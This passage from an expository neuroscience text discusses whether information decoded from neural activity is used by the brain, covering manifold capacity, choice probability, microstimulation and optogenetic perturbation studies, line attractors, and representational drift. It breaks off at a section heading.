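The artificial networks that best predict activity in visual cortex seem to have object manifolds that are high-dimensional but well separated. *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex* (Bonner, Elmoznino and Conwell, 2024) found this pattern by comparing 492 networks with human fMRI responses to scenes. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* also found that networks with higher overall dimensionality predicted brain responses better, and that the effect was strongest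 in high-level visual areas. This fits the finding that IT keeps information about an object's position, size and pose.

The capacities in the table are for the case where the researcher knows every point on each manifold. Chung and colleagues did not address whether weights fitted to a few views of an object would work on its other views, so researchers still need to test the weights on held-out views.

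### Capacity for continuous variables

Slatton and colleagues extended the theory to continuous variables such as position and size, with a manifold of responses for each of P values of the variable. When each manifold is a single point and no error is allowed, the capacity is 1, half of Cover's value. This is because each point gives one equation that the weights must satisfy exactly, and N weights can satisfy N independent equations.

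Capacity rises with the tolerance ε and, as with classification, falls as the manifolds get larger or gain dimensions. For random points, the tolerance matters only relative to the spread of the values:

ε(equivalent) = ε / (σ√(1 − ρ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the values and ρ is the correlation between them. Capacities are comparable only if the relative tolerance is the same, because an error of 1 cm is a strict limit if positions vary by 2 cm and a loose one if they vary by 50 cm.

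Slatton and colleagues applied the method to Majaj and colleagues' monkey recordings. They divided the range of each variable into five intervals and took the responses to 15 images from each. The backgrounds and the object's other properties varied across images. Capacity for size, horizontal position and vertical position rose from the image's pixels to V4 and again to IT, so a readout from IT would need fewer neurons than one from V4 to reach the same accuracy. The calculation concerns readout weights for the sampled images and does not test those weights on new images, but earlier decoders tested on held-out images from the same dataset ranked the stages in the same order.

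## Deciding whether decoded information is used by the brain

Suppose a monkey reports whether a field of dots is moving left or right, and two of its neurons respond to the motion. Each fires on average 20 spikes per second for leftward motion and 30 for rightward motion, with independent noise of standard deviation 5 spikes per second. A downstream cell controls the monkey's answer but gets input only from neuron 1. The monkey answers "right" whenever neuron 1 fires above 25 spikes per second.

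| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Readout of neuron 1 | 84% |
| Readout of neuron 2 | 84% |
| Best readout of both neurons | 92% |
| The monkey | 84% |

Neuron 2 has no influence on the monkey's answer, but the decoding scores don't show this. The best readout weights the two neurons equally and does better than the monkey.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that neuroscientists often overlook the difference between information that can be decoded from neural activity and information the brain uses. They use the term "decoder's dictum" for the assumption that successful decoding is strong evidence about what the activity represents. By "representation" they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Neuron 2's activity does not meet this definition.

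In their account, the dictum rests on the idea that a linear classifier roughly models a neuron, so whatever the classifier can decode is probably in a format the brain can use. They quote Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), who go further and define any property that a linear readout can extract as "explicitly represented".

Ritchie and colleagues argue that decoding information from brain activity with a classifier does not show that the brain uses that information. A linear classifier is simple, but it will exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one fMRI study they cite, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from MT, an area specialised for motion, even though most MT neurons are tuned to direction and fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Later work traced the difference in accuracy to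 a response bias that is present in the early visual areas but not in MT.

Ritchie and colleagues conclude that decoding cannot show that information is even usable, which seems too strong for recordings from single neurons. No neuron takes a weighted sum of voxels, but a neuron could take a weighted sum of other neurons' firing rates. A defender of the dictum could therefore blame the scanner for this part of the problem. But even with recordings from single neurons, decoding doesn't show that the brain uses the information, because neuron 2's signal is usable and the monkey still doesn't use it.

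A decoder can also succeed when the system stores the information in a different form from the one decoded. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This could happen, for example, with ten units that each stand for one digit from 0 to 9. Adding the activity of the units for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 gives the last binary digit, even though the system doesn't use binary.

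### Objections to the idea of a neural code

Other critics object to describing neurons as a code at all. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) accepts that neural activity corresponds to features of the world but denies that this correspondence amounts to representation or explains what causes behaviour.

*Neural coding* (Brette, 2019), a reply to commentators, discusses the cells that set the rhythm of the heart. They fire faster when a person runs, so an experimenter could estimate running speed from their firing rate, but few people would say the heart encodes speed. Brette argues that "decoding" literally describes only what the experimenter does, which is to turn spikes back into a stimulus the experimenter already knows. The brain has no separate access to the stimulus. If something inside the brain had to interpret the code, we would have to explain how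 that interpreter understood it.

György Buzsáki makes a related objection in *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019). A neuron receives only the spikes of other neurons, so it cannot compare spikes with stimuli as an experimenter can. In his view, activity gains meaning through the actions it leads to and their consequences.

The problem of the interpreter has a fairly simple answer. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever process the activity feeds into, provided that process performs the task in question. The monkey's downstream cell fits this definition. It only has to respond when neuron 1 fires enough spikes, and it can do so without any understanding that the spikes are about motion.

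Barack and Jaegle (2019) defend coding more generally, arguing that Brette mischaracterises the causal claims involved and that breaking a system into parts in this way is coherent and useful for building models of the brain. Brette argues that pairing one component with one behaviour cannot explain a system whose parts constantly affect one another. That is a fair warning for areas with strong feedback, but researchers can still ask how changing a particular pattern of activity affects behaviour.

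The heart example is harder to dismiss because it shows that an experimenter can reliably decode a variable from a signal that doesn't represent it. The experimenter chooses the decoder's labels, so the experiment has to rule out other variables that could explain the decoding.

### Separating information from use

Baker and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from using "representation" in three senses. In the first, any activity that carries information about something represents it. In the second, the information must also be relevant to a goal or in a usable format, and linear decoding is a typical test. In the third, the activity must affect later processing or behaviour.

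They don't rank the three senses. The third excludes some states that matter, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound and will only later understand. Showing that activity has an effect also doesn't establish what the activity represents. Researchers have known for decades that cells in a frog's optic tectum respond to small dark moving spots and help it catch prey, but they still debate whether the cells represent food or small moving objects.

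In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues ran at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they thought about representation in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and none reported the reverse.

Pohl and colleagues divide the evidence differently, into sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They define the first three with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, is how variable something is, and mutual information, I, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

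The running example is the ripeness of an apple. Suppose half the apples are ripe, half come in red packaging and half in green, and the two properties are unrelated. A group of neurons produces a different pattern for each of the four combinations, without noise. Below, s is ripeness, n is packaging colour and r is the neural response.

| Dimension | Measure | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: how well the response reveals ripeness | I(s;r) / H(s) | 1/1 = 1 |
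| Specificity: how much of the response ripeness explains | I(s;r) / H(r) | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Invariance: how little the response depends on packaging once ripeness is fixed | 1 − I(n;r given s) / H(r given s) | 1 − 1/1 = 0 |
| Functionality: whether later processes use the information | An intervention, ideally | Unknown |

Decoding accuracy mainly measures sensitivity, so it would be perfect here despite low specificity and no invariance. The brain could still use the information, because a downstream cell could sum the responses in a way that cancels the effect of packaging.

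The measures also depend on which features the experimenter considers. If every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green, neurons that respond only to colour will seem to represent ripeness. Testing ripe and unripe apples of the same colour would reveal the mistake. The same kind of control would work for the heart cells, whose firing should also rise when someone is frightened but sitting still.

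Pohl and colleagues believe that neuroscientists implicitly agree about what characterizes representation, while the answers to Baker and colleagues' poll varied. Under both frameworks, a decoding paper needs causal evidence to claim that the brain uses the decoded information.

### Activity that cancels at the muscles

For most brain areas, nobody knows how downstream cells weight their inputs. Motor cortex is a partial exception, because researchers can record muscles along with neurons and estimate how muscle activity depends on neural activity.

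Suppose the drive to a muscle is the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and both neurons fire at 20 spikes per second at rest. The rates change to 30 and 10 when a monkey plans a reach to the left, and to 10 and 30 when it plans a reach to the right. The sum stays at 40, so the muscle does nothing, but the difference between the rates is +20 or −20, so an experimenter can tell which reach is coming.

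Directions in activity space that leave the muscles unaffected, like this difference, are called output-null, and those that drive the muscles, like the sum, are called output-potent. In *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014), Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues proposed that this arrangement lets monkeys prepare a reach without starting it too early. They found that preparatory activity in motor cortex lay largely in output-null directions.

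The brain may still need activity that does not drive the muscles directly. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes this output-null activity as essential to the overall computation. In the example, connections between the neurons could later convert the difference into a change in the sum. Activity can therefore be called unused only with respect to a particular reader at a particular time.

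Other areas may hold back movement differently. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* reports recordings from a frontal area that helps control smooth eye movements. Neurons whose firing changed more during preparation also tended to change more during movement, with correlations of 0.55 in one monkey and 0.17 in the other. Preparatory and movement activity therefore seem to overlap in this area, although a correlation across neurons does not show whether the shared activity reaches the eye muscles.

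### Comparing the decoder's errors with the subject's

Researchers can test whether the brain uses decoded information without intervening, by checking whether a readout makes the same mistakes as the subject. Similar overall accuracy is only weak evidence of use, since neuron 2 and the monkey are both right 84% of the time. Majaj and colleagues' comparison of IT readouts with people was more demanding, but it also used average scores.

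A trial-by-trial comparison is stricter. Neuron 1's readout is wrong on every trial the monkey gets wrong, whereas neuron 2's is wrong on only 16% of those trials, no more often than on trials the monkey gets right.

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, scanned people's brains while they told shapes apart. They could decode the category of shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a later area involved in recognising objects. The pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones only in the later area. They concluded that the brain reads out only some decodable patterns during the task.

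The positive result is more convincing than the negative one. If most errors arise after the early visual areas, the patterns there will be equally good on correct and incorrect trials, even though the later area depends on them. The same would be true of patterns in a healthy retina. But a lapse of attention could also produce the positive result, by weakening the pattern and separately causing the error. Such lapses could also explain the drop in CCGP on error trials in Bernardi and colleagues' study.

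### Distance from the boundary and reaction time

Ritchie and colleagues think that a link with behaviour is more persuasive when it follows from a psychological model of how people decide. In signal detection theory, an observer compares the evidence with a boundary, much as a linear classifier does. A common extension of the theory predicts faster decisions when the evidence is further from the boundary. Two studies, one with fMRI and one with magnetic recordings from outside the head, trained classifiers on brain activity and confirmed that people categorised objects faster when the activity was further from the classifier's boundary.

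Ritchie and colleagues argue that when distance in a format predicts behaviour, it is implausible that the information is in the wrong format for the brain to use. They add that such results do not settle what the activity represents.

Neuron 2 could also pass this test. Suppose weak rightward motion makes both neurons fire at 26 on average, and strong rightward motion makes both fire at 32. For both neurons, the average distance from the boundary at 25 is then 1 for weak motion and 7 for strong motion. If the monkey responds faster to strong motion, the distance for neuron 2 will predict reaction time. A better test repeats the same stimulus, so that differences in the stimulus can't produce the correlation. With fMRI, researchers also have to consider that a longer decision can itself change the blood response.

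### Choice probability

Choice probability applies this control to single neurons. The experimenter repeats the same stimulus, often an ambiguous one, and sorts the trials by the subject's answer, "left" or "right". The choice probability is the chance that a firing rate picked at random from the "right" trials is higher than one picked at random from the "left" trials. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's firing is unrelated to the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. If a neuron averages 22 spikes per second before "right" and 20 before "left", with a standard deviation of 5 in both cases, its choice probability is about 0.61.

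Pohl and colleagues describe several experiments of this kind. In one, monkeys watched a moving pattern that looked like a rotating transparent cylinder. The pattern was equally consistent with rotation in either direction, but activity in MT predicted which direction the monkeys reported. In another, the activity of single neurons in V1 predicted the orientation that monkeys reported, even when the stimulus had no orientation.

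These results suggest that random variation in sensory neurons influences what the animal perceives. The animal's decision could also influence its sensory neurons. Pohl and colleagues cite a human study in which choice-related activity fed back from motor areas to early visual areas. If a neuron's activity predicts the choice only late in the trial, it may reflect a decision the brain has already made.

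A population's activity can predict both the stimulus and the choice even if the stimulus information it carries does not inform the choice. One pattern of activity might carry the direction of motion, while a separate pattern reflects a habit of answering "right". Some researchers have therefore proposed measuring intersection information, which Pohl and colleagues describe as the information shared by the stimulus, the activity and the choice.

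### Why an unused neuron can predict behaviour

All these tests can give a positive result for neuron 2 if it shares noise with neuron 1, which could happen if both receive input from the same earlier cell. The table gives the results for neuron 2 when the noise is independent and when it has a correlation of 0.5. The choice probabilities are for an ambiguous stimulus that makes both neurons fire at 25 on average.

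| Result for neuron 2 | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Readout wrong when the monkey is right | 16% | 11% |
| Readout wrong when the monkey is wrong | 16% | 39% |
| Choice probability | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Neuron 2 still has no connection to the downstream cell, but its errors now tend to match the monkey's because the same fluctuations affect both neurons. Attention, arousal and feedback from other areas can have the same effect. Repeating an identical stimulus rules out the stimulus as a shared cause, but it doesn't rule out these other causes.

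If the experimenter has also recorded neuron 1, its firing rate will completely account for the link between neuron 2 and the choice. Among trials on which neuron 1 fires at the same rate, neuron 2 no longer predicts the choice. But an experimenter who has recorded only neuron 2 cannot make this comparison, and no real experiment records most of the neurons that could have neuron 1's role.

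## Perturbing neurons along a decoded direction

An experimenter who had recorded only neuron 2 could test whether it affects the answers by changing its firing. Suppose the motion is ambiguous, so both neurons average 25 spikes per second, and the experimenter adds 5 spikes per second to one neuron on a random half of the trials. Stimulating neuron 1 raises the share of "right" answers from 50% to 84%, while stimulating neuron 2 leaves it at 50%. Neuron 2 has no effect even if the neurons share noise, because that noise doesn't affect which trials get the extra spikes.

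Perturbation experiments support causal claims mainly because the experimenter randomises the perturbation. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, point out that only relationships with the randomised variable are causal. If stimulating area A changes both area B and the animal's behaviour, then A influences both, but B may not influence the behaviour.

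### The ideal experiment

For a whole population, the ideal experiment has four steps:

1. Estimate the coding direction from trials without stimulation.
2. On randomly chosen trials, change each neuron's firing in proportion to its entry in that direction.
3. Compare the change in behaviour with a prediction made in advance.
4. On other trials, push activity equally far in a control direction.

In the example, the coding direction is (10, 10), because both neurons fire at 20 spikes per second for leftward motion and 30 for rightward motion. Adding (5, 5) to the response to ambiguous motion gives (30, 30), so the monkey should answer as it does for rightward motion. A control push of (5, −5) has the same length but is perpendicular to the coding direction. The table gives the share of "right" answers for two possible downstream cells, one that receives input only from neuron 1 and one that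 adds the two rates and has a threshold of 50.

| Push | Cell with input from neuron 1 | Cell that adds both neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| (5, 5), along the coding direction | 84% | 92% |
| (5, −5), the control | 84% | 50% |

Pushing activity along the coding direction changes the answers in both cases, so only the control push can distinguish them. A push **p** changes a downstream cell's weighted sum by **w**·**p**, where **w** is the vector of that cell's weights. Any push that is not at right angles to **w** therefore has some effect, so several control directions are better than one.

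A perturbation should follow the coding direction, not the weights of a fitted decoder. In Haufe and colleagues' numerical example, only channel 1's average differed between the two classes, but the best decoding weight was twice as large for channel 2. A perturbation along those weights would therefore mostly change channel 2.

### What the available methods can do

In an artificial network, researchers can add any vector they like to the activations. No method does this in a brain.

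Microstimulation passes a small current through an electrode and makes nearby neurons fire. It cannot raise one neuron's firing rate while lowering its neighbour's, and it also excites fibres passing through the area. The current adds noise too. According to *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex*, stimulation often makes judgements less precise as well as biasing them, and at about 80 microamps or more the loss of precision outweighs the bias.

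Chemical inactivation usually uses muscimol, a drug that silences neurons around the injection site. Its effect lasts too long to switch on and off between trials, and it pushes every affected neuron's firing rate towards zero, regardless of the coding direction.

Optogenetics makes neurons sensitive to light by giving them a gene for a light-sensitive protein. Researchers can restrict the gene to one cell type, but ordinary illumination still drives all the lit cells that carry it together. Holographic optogenetics shapes a laser beam into spots that hit individually chosen cells. This method comes closest to perturbing neurons along a decoded direction, although experimenters can typically reach only a small share of the neurons in an area.

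### Motion judgements in MT

Microstimulation is most useful where neighbouring neurons share a preference, because exciting them together shifts population activity in a direction that corresponds to that preference. In the motion area MT, more than 90% of neurons are selective for the direction of motion, and neurons with the same preferred direction form columns.

Salzman, Britten and Newsome used this arrangement in 1990 to bias what monkeys reported seeing. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment and related work. Monkeys watched a display in which some dots moved together and the rest moved at random, then looked at one of two lights to report the direction. The dots that moved together went either in the preferred direction of the neurons at the electrode or in the opposite direction. On a random half of the trials,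 a 10-microamp current stimulated neurons within roughly 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip.

The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found that stimulation significantly affected choices at 30. At 29 of those 30, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. If the effect at each site had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 29 such results would be about 3 in 100 million.

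They expressed the size of the effect as an equivalent change in the stimulus. Stimulation shifted choices as much as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction at one site, and another 20.1% at a second site. These effects are large, given that in one recording session a monkey needed only about 6% of the dots to move together to be right 82% of the time.

Two sites 250 micrometres apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. This is close to an ideal control because the current was the same and only the neurons' preferred direction differed. Stimulation had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the neurons covered. The positions of the two lights also varied between experiments, so the current probably changed the perceived motion instead of directly triggering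 an eye movement.

Damage to MT had a matching effect. After a small lesion, monkeys needed 3 to 8 times as much correlated motion on the side of the visual field opposite the lesion, but they could still see faint stationary stripes there as well as before. They recovered within a week. A complete lesion of MT in one hemisphere left a permanent but smaller deficit, so other pathways can partly take over.

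Some MT neurons that carry direction information influence the choice more than others. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes stimulation at 102 sites during a similar task. The effect on direction judgements depended on how strongly the neurons were also tuned to binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that signals depth.

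### Face-selective sites in IT

Neurons that prefer faces also cluster. In Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, two monkeys saw noisy images for 54 milliseconds and reported whether each was a face. The researchers stimulated 31 face-selective sites (d′ above 1 for faces against other objects) and 55 less selective sites.

Stimulation shifted choices towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites and at only one of the other 55. That site had a d′ of 0.94, just below the cutoff. No site showed a significant shift towards "non-face".

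The effect also depended on the timing of the current, which was delivered in 50-millisecond bursts. More selective sites had larger effects when the burst came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the image appeared (r = 0.64) or in the following 50 milliseconds (r = 0.54). Bursts in the first 50 milliseconds, before IT normally responds, showed no significant correlation. A general urge to choose the "face" target would not explain this dependence on both selectivity and timing.

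In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller and colleagues (2017) trained monkeys to report whether two faces had the same identity. Stimulating the centre of a face patch strongly disrupted these judgements. It left judgements about many other objects intact but affected some, including apples and cartoon houses, and even some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch.

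These results show that the patches can influence how a monkey perceives identity, but they do not test the axis model. In that model, each cell responds according to a face's position along one direction in a space of facial features. Neighbouring cells can have very different axes, so a current that excites them all does not predictably make the face look, say, wider or darker. Researchers could test the model by exciting only cells with similar axes and predicting which face the monkey would confuse with the original.

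Even for broad categories, a site's preference does not always predict the effect of stimulating it. *It is not just the category* reports that stimulating a body-preferring patch changed monkeys' choices for images of inanimate objects as well as bodies. The effect also depended on where the choice targets were.

### Silencing small parts of IT

In *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) tested whether monkeys need particular parts of IT to recognise particular objects. They injected muscimol at 25 sites in two monkeys, silencing a region about 2.5 mm across each time. The monkeys then did 6 or 10 tasks, such as telling chairs from dogs, in images with varied views and backgrounds.

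Silencing neurons can bias choices as well as remove information. If neuron 2 went silent in the motion example, a downstream cell that added both rates would almost never reach its threshold of 50, and the monkey would answer "left" nearly every time. The researchers therefore focused on d′, which separates the ability to tell the objects apart from a bias towards one answer.

| Trials | Change in d′ |
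|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.20 |
| Object on the same side as the injection | −0.17 |
| Object on the opposite side | −0.26 |
| Most affected task, object on the opposite side | −0.56 |
| Least affected task, object on the opposite side | −0.14 |

For a task with a d′ of 2, a drop of 0.56 in d′ would lower accuracy from 84% to 76%. Noise alone would make some tasks look more affected than others, so the researchers used half of the trials to choose the most and least affected tasks and the other half to measure the drops. They estimate that a typical injection affected about a quarter of the tasks. Injections less than 1 mm apart impaired nearly the same tasks.

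For 11 sites, they also had recordings from neurons near the injection. They trained linear classifiers on this activity to tell the objects apart, and the injections impaired performance most on the tasks where these classifiers did well. The strength of the neurons' responses did not predict the deficits. This makes sense, because a neuron that fires at 50 spikes per second for both chairs and dogs responds strongly but cannot help distinguish them.

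This is good evidence that the monkeys used the kind of information a linear readout can extract. The fit may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the distance cutoff for neurons that best predicted the deficits. But they gave the models based on response strength the same advantage, and those models still failed.

Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, suppressed clusters of face-selective neurons with light and with drugs, and the monkeys became worse at telling male from female faces. The effects were small overall, probably because the rest of inferior temporal cortex was still working. Silencing neurons does not show which direction in activity space matters, because it removes everything they contribute.

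### Stimulating chosen cells in mouse visual cortex

Neurons that prefer the same orientation are scattered among others in mouse visual cortex, so an electrode cannot stimulate them alone. Marshel and colleagues (2019) used holographic optogenetics to do this in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*. They trained mice to respond differently to two orientations of stripes, identified cells that preferred each one, and stimulated one set or the other. The mice gave the response they had learned for the orientation those cells preferred, even in the dark.

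This design has a built-in control. Both sets of cells are in the same tissue and receive the same kind of stimulation, but the predicted responses differ. Heating, a visible flash or general arousal would affect both conditions.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling visually guided behavior by holographic recalling of cortical ensembles*, found that stimulating as few as two neurons can change a mouse's behavior. They looked for cells whose activation tended to set off a whole group that normally fired together. Stimulating two such cells from a group relevant to the task improved mice's performance and could trigger the trained response without any visual stimulus. Stimulating unselective cells made performance worse.

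In both studies, the activity spread to other neurons with related preferences. The resulting change in population activity was therefore much larger than the change the experimenters imposed directly, and the cortex determined part of its direction. This spread helps explain how stimulating so few cells could change behaviour, but it also makes it impossible to attribute the effect to those cells alone.

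### A line attractor in the hypothalamus

A coding direction can also matter because of how activity changes over time. A line attractor is a line of activity patterns, each of which tends to persist. Activity pushed along the line stays near its new position, but activity pushed off the line returns to it.

Suppose activity along the line keeps 99% of its value at each time step, while activity in other directions keeps only 50%. Ten steps after a push, 90% of its effect remains if the push was along the line, and 0.1% if it was in another direction. Repeated inputs along the line therefore add up. Just after the third of three equal pushes ten steps apart, the activity is 2.7 times the size of a single push if the pushes were along the line, and about 1.0 times if they were in another direction.

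In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice watching other mice fight. They fitted a model to the recordings and identified a direction along which activity changed slowly. The researchers had proposed that activity along this direction represents the intensity of an aggressive state. They then used holographic optogenetics to stimulate cells that contributed either to this direction or to another. The activity evoked by pulses to the first group added up and persisted, while the effect of pulses to the second group faded quickly.

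The recordings predicted both results, so this experiment is one of the best tests of a direction estimated from population activity. But the mice had their heads fixed and could not attack, so it tested how the activity evolves, not whether perturbing the activity makes a mouse more aggressive.

In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to remove receptors for two signalling molecules, oxytocin and vasopressin, from these neurons. The line attractor disappeared and the mice attacked less, but the neurons' tuning to particular behaviours was only slightly weaker, so a decoder of behaviour could still have worked fairly well. Removing the receptors may also affect aggression in other ways, so the evidence that the attractor contributes to attacks is less direct than the evidence that it exists.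 In a later review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) still say only that line attractors "may" encode the intensity and duration of such states.

### Pushes outside the range of natural activity

The experiments with brain-controlled cursors showed that natural activity occupies only a small part of activity space. Stimulation can create patterns outside that part. Jazayeri and Afraz argue that researchers should interpret perturbations that do this differently from those that keep activity within its natural range.

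It is hard to perturb neurons without creating unnatural activity. If natural activity varies in 10 directions out of 1,000, a perturbation in a random direction will on average have only 1% of its squared length in those 10. A perturbation can also create a pattern that is natural for the stimulated neurons but unnatural for the brain as a whole, if other neurons that normally change with them do not.

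Perturbing neurons in an unnatural way can have effects that are of little use for understanding their normal function. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment that stimulated the retina with spots of light about the width of a single colour-sensitive cell. People reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. A researcher who had begun with this experiment might have missed the basic principle that colour vision relies on three types of cell.

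Some unnatural pushes still have effects that fit the neurons' tuning, as in MT. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) describes a patient who saw a blue-purple colour when doctors stimulated a site that responded most to that colour. Jazayeri and Afraz consider such a specific effect especially informative because it suggests that the unnatural parts of the pattern did not matter for the behaviour.

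A null result from an unnatural push is much weaker evidence. The area may be irrelevant, but the push may also have involved too few neurons or missed the direction that matters, or other neurons may have compensated. In mice, for example, the premotor cortex in one hemisphere can compensate for the other. When researchers silenced it in one hemisphere, activity that prepared a movement remained selective for that movement, but silencing it in both largely disrupted this selectivity, even after they accounted for the larger volume of silenced tissue.

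Redundancy can also produce a null result. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and a downstream cell averages them, silencing five will hardly change the average, even though those five contribute as much as any others. A null result is more informative when the perturbation resembles natural activity, but even then the researchers may have perturbed too few neurons.

### What each outcome supports

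| Can a decoder read the variable? | Effect of the perturbation | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Behaviour shifts as predicted, and control pushes do not have the same effect | Activity along this direction influences the behaviour in this task |
| Yes | Behaviour changes, but equally for control pushes | The neurons influence behaviour, but this direction has no special role |
| Yes | None, after a natural push | These neurons probably do not drive the behaviour on their own |
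| Yes | None, after an unnatural push | Very little |
| No | Behaviour changes | The decoder or recording missed something, or the push acted through other signals |
| No | None | No evidence of a role, but no proof that there is none |

The case in the fifth row occurs in practice. Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity from fMRI scans of the face patches, yet stimulating face patches disrupts identity judgements. A researcher with only the scans would have wrongly concluded that the patches play no role in those judgements.

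### Which directions have causal support

Most of the coding directions discussed so far have much better evidence from decoding than from perturbation.

| Variable and area | Causal evidence |
|---|---|
| Direction of motion, macaque MT | Strong: stimulation shifts answers as predicted, and lesions impair performance |
| Face or non-face, macaque IT | Good: the effect depends on the site's selectivity and on timing |
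| Orientation of stripes, mouse visual cortex | Good for trained tasks, though activity spreads beyond the chosen cells |
| Differences between objects, macaque IT | Moderate: local decoding predicts the effects of silencing, but nobody pushed activity along the decoded directions |
| Intensity of an aggressive state, mouse hypothalamus | Good for how activity persists, indirect for behaviour |
| Features of individual faces, macaque face patches | Stimulation disrupts identity judgements but does not test the axes |
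| Position, size and pose of objects, macaque IT | Decoding only |
| Context in an abstract format, hippocampus and frontal cortex | Decoding, and a correlation with errors |

Reach direction in motor cortex is hard to place in the table. Stimulating motor cortex produces movements, so the area has a causal role, but the same movements could result whether its neurons specify direction, muscle activity or something else.

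The abstract code for context would be especially worth testing. If the monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' study use the same context direction for every image, shifting activity along it before an image appears should make them follow the other context's rules for all four images. If each image depends on its own context signal, shifting activity along a direction estimated from two of the images should change the monkeys' answers for those two but not for the others. Neurons that prefer different contexts are probably mixed together in these areas, so experimenters would need to control cells individually.

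## Checking whether a readout lasts from day to day

Perturbing activity along a coding direction requires a current estimate of that direction, and last month's estimate may be out of date. In some brain areas, neurons gradually change how they respond to the same stimulus or behaviour while the animal performs as well as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. It is much slower than the switch in the face patches, which happens within a single response. Drift matters to anyone who wants to reuse a readout, including people who control computers through implanted electrodes.

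### Fixed and refitted readouts

The basic test has four steps:

1. Record the same neurons on several days, and keep only those identified with confidence on every day.
2. Fit a linear readout to some of the trials from day 1 and measure its accuracy on the others.
3. Apply the same weights and constant to the later days.
4. For each later day, also fit a new readout to the same neurons and test it on held-out trials from that day.

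If the fixed readout gets worse and the refitted one doesn't, a linear readout can still recover the information, but it needs different weights. If both get worse, the neurons may carry less information or the recording may have deteriorated.

Suppose the noise is equal in all directions, and the coding direction keeps its length but turns by an angle θ. The fixed readout picks up only the part of the signal that still lies along its weights:

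d′(fixed) = d′(refitted) × cos θ

| Turn | d′ of fixed readout | Accuracy of fixed readout | Accuracy of refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 30° | 1.7 | 81% | 84% |
| 60° | 1 | 69% | 84% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 120° | −1 | 31% | 84% |

A 60° turn can happen without any neuron reversing its preference. If ten neurons carry the signal equally on day 1, and five of them later lose it while five others gain it, the cosine is 5/10 and d′ halves. If those first five had reversed their preferences instead, the fixed readout would be at chance.

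The table assumes that the decision boundary stays midway between the two classes. A change in baseline firing can violate this assumption and cause errors even if the coding direction hasn't moved. If the change raises every output by one standard deviation of the noise, accuracy falls from 84% to 74%. Refitting only the constant would fix this, so that is worth trying before concluding that the direction has turned.

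### A month in parietal cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of five mice for up to a month. This area is involved in turning what an animal sees into movement. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which black or white walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right. They had already learned the task and performed it almost perfectly. When the researchers silenced the area in other mice, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance.

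On any one day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about the trial type, but only about 2% of such neurons did so on every day they were identified. A linear decoder refitted each day performed about equally well every day. A decoder trained on one day and tested on later ones did worse as the interval grew, though it stayed above chance. Only about 5% of cells switched their preference from one trial type to the other. Most changes were gains or losses of selectivity, as in the ten-neuron example.

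Using only the steadiest cells to avoid drift could discard the signals the mouse most needs. In these mice, the 20 most consistent cells carried good, lasting information about the final turn but little about the trial type before it. Over intervals of up to a week, the 20 least consistent cells did better for most of the trial. Silencing the area during the first half of the trial greatly impaired performance, while silencing it during the second half had no significant effect.

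Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed the same recordings to decode continuous variables. Readouts refitted each day estimated the mouse's position in the 4.5-metre maze with an average error of 47 cm, compared with about 150 cm by chance. When the researchers tested a readout on a different day from the one it was fitted on, its error grew with the number of days between the two.

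They also fitted one set of weights to all the days together, and its error was only slightly higher than that of the daily readouts. One set of weights could therefore work well across those days, which spanned one to two weeks, but this result does not show that the weights would work on a day they were not fitted to.

### A month in olfactory cortex

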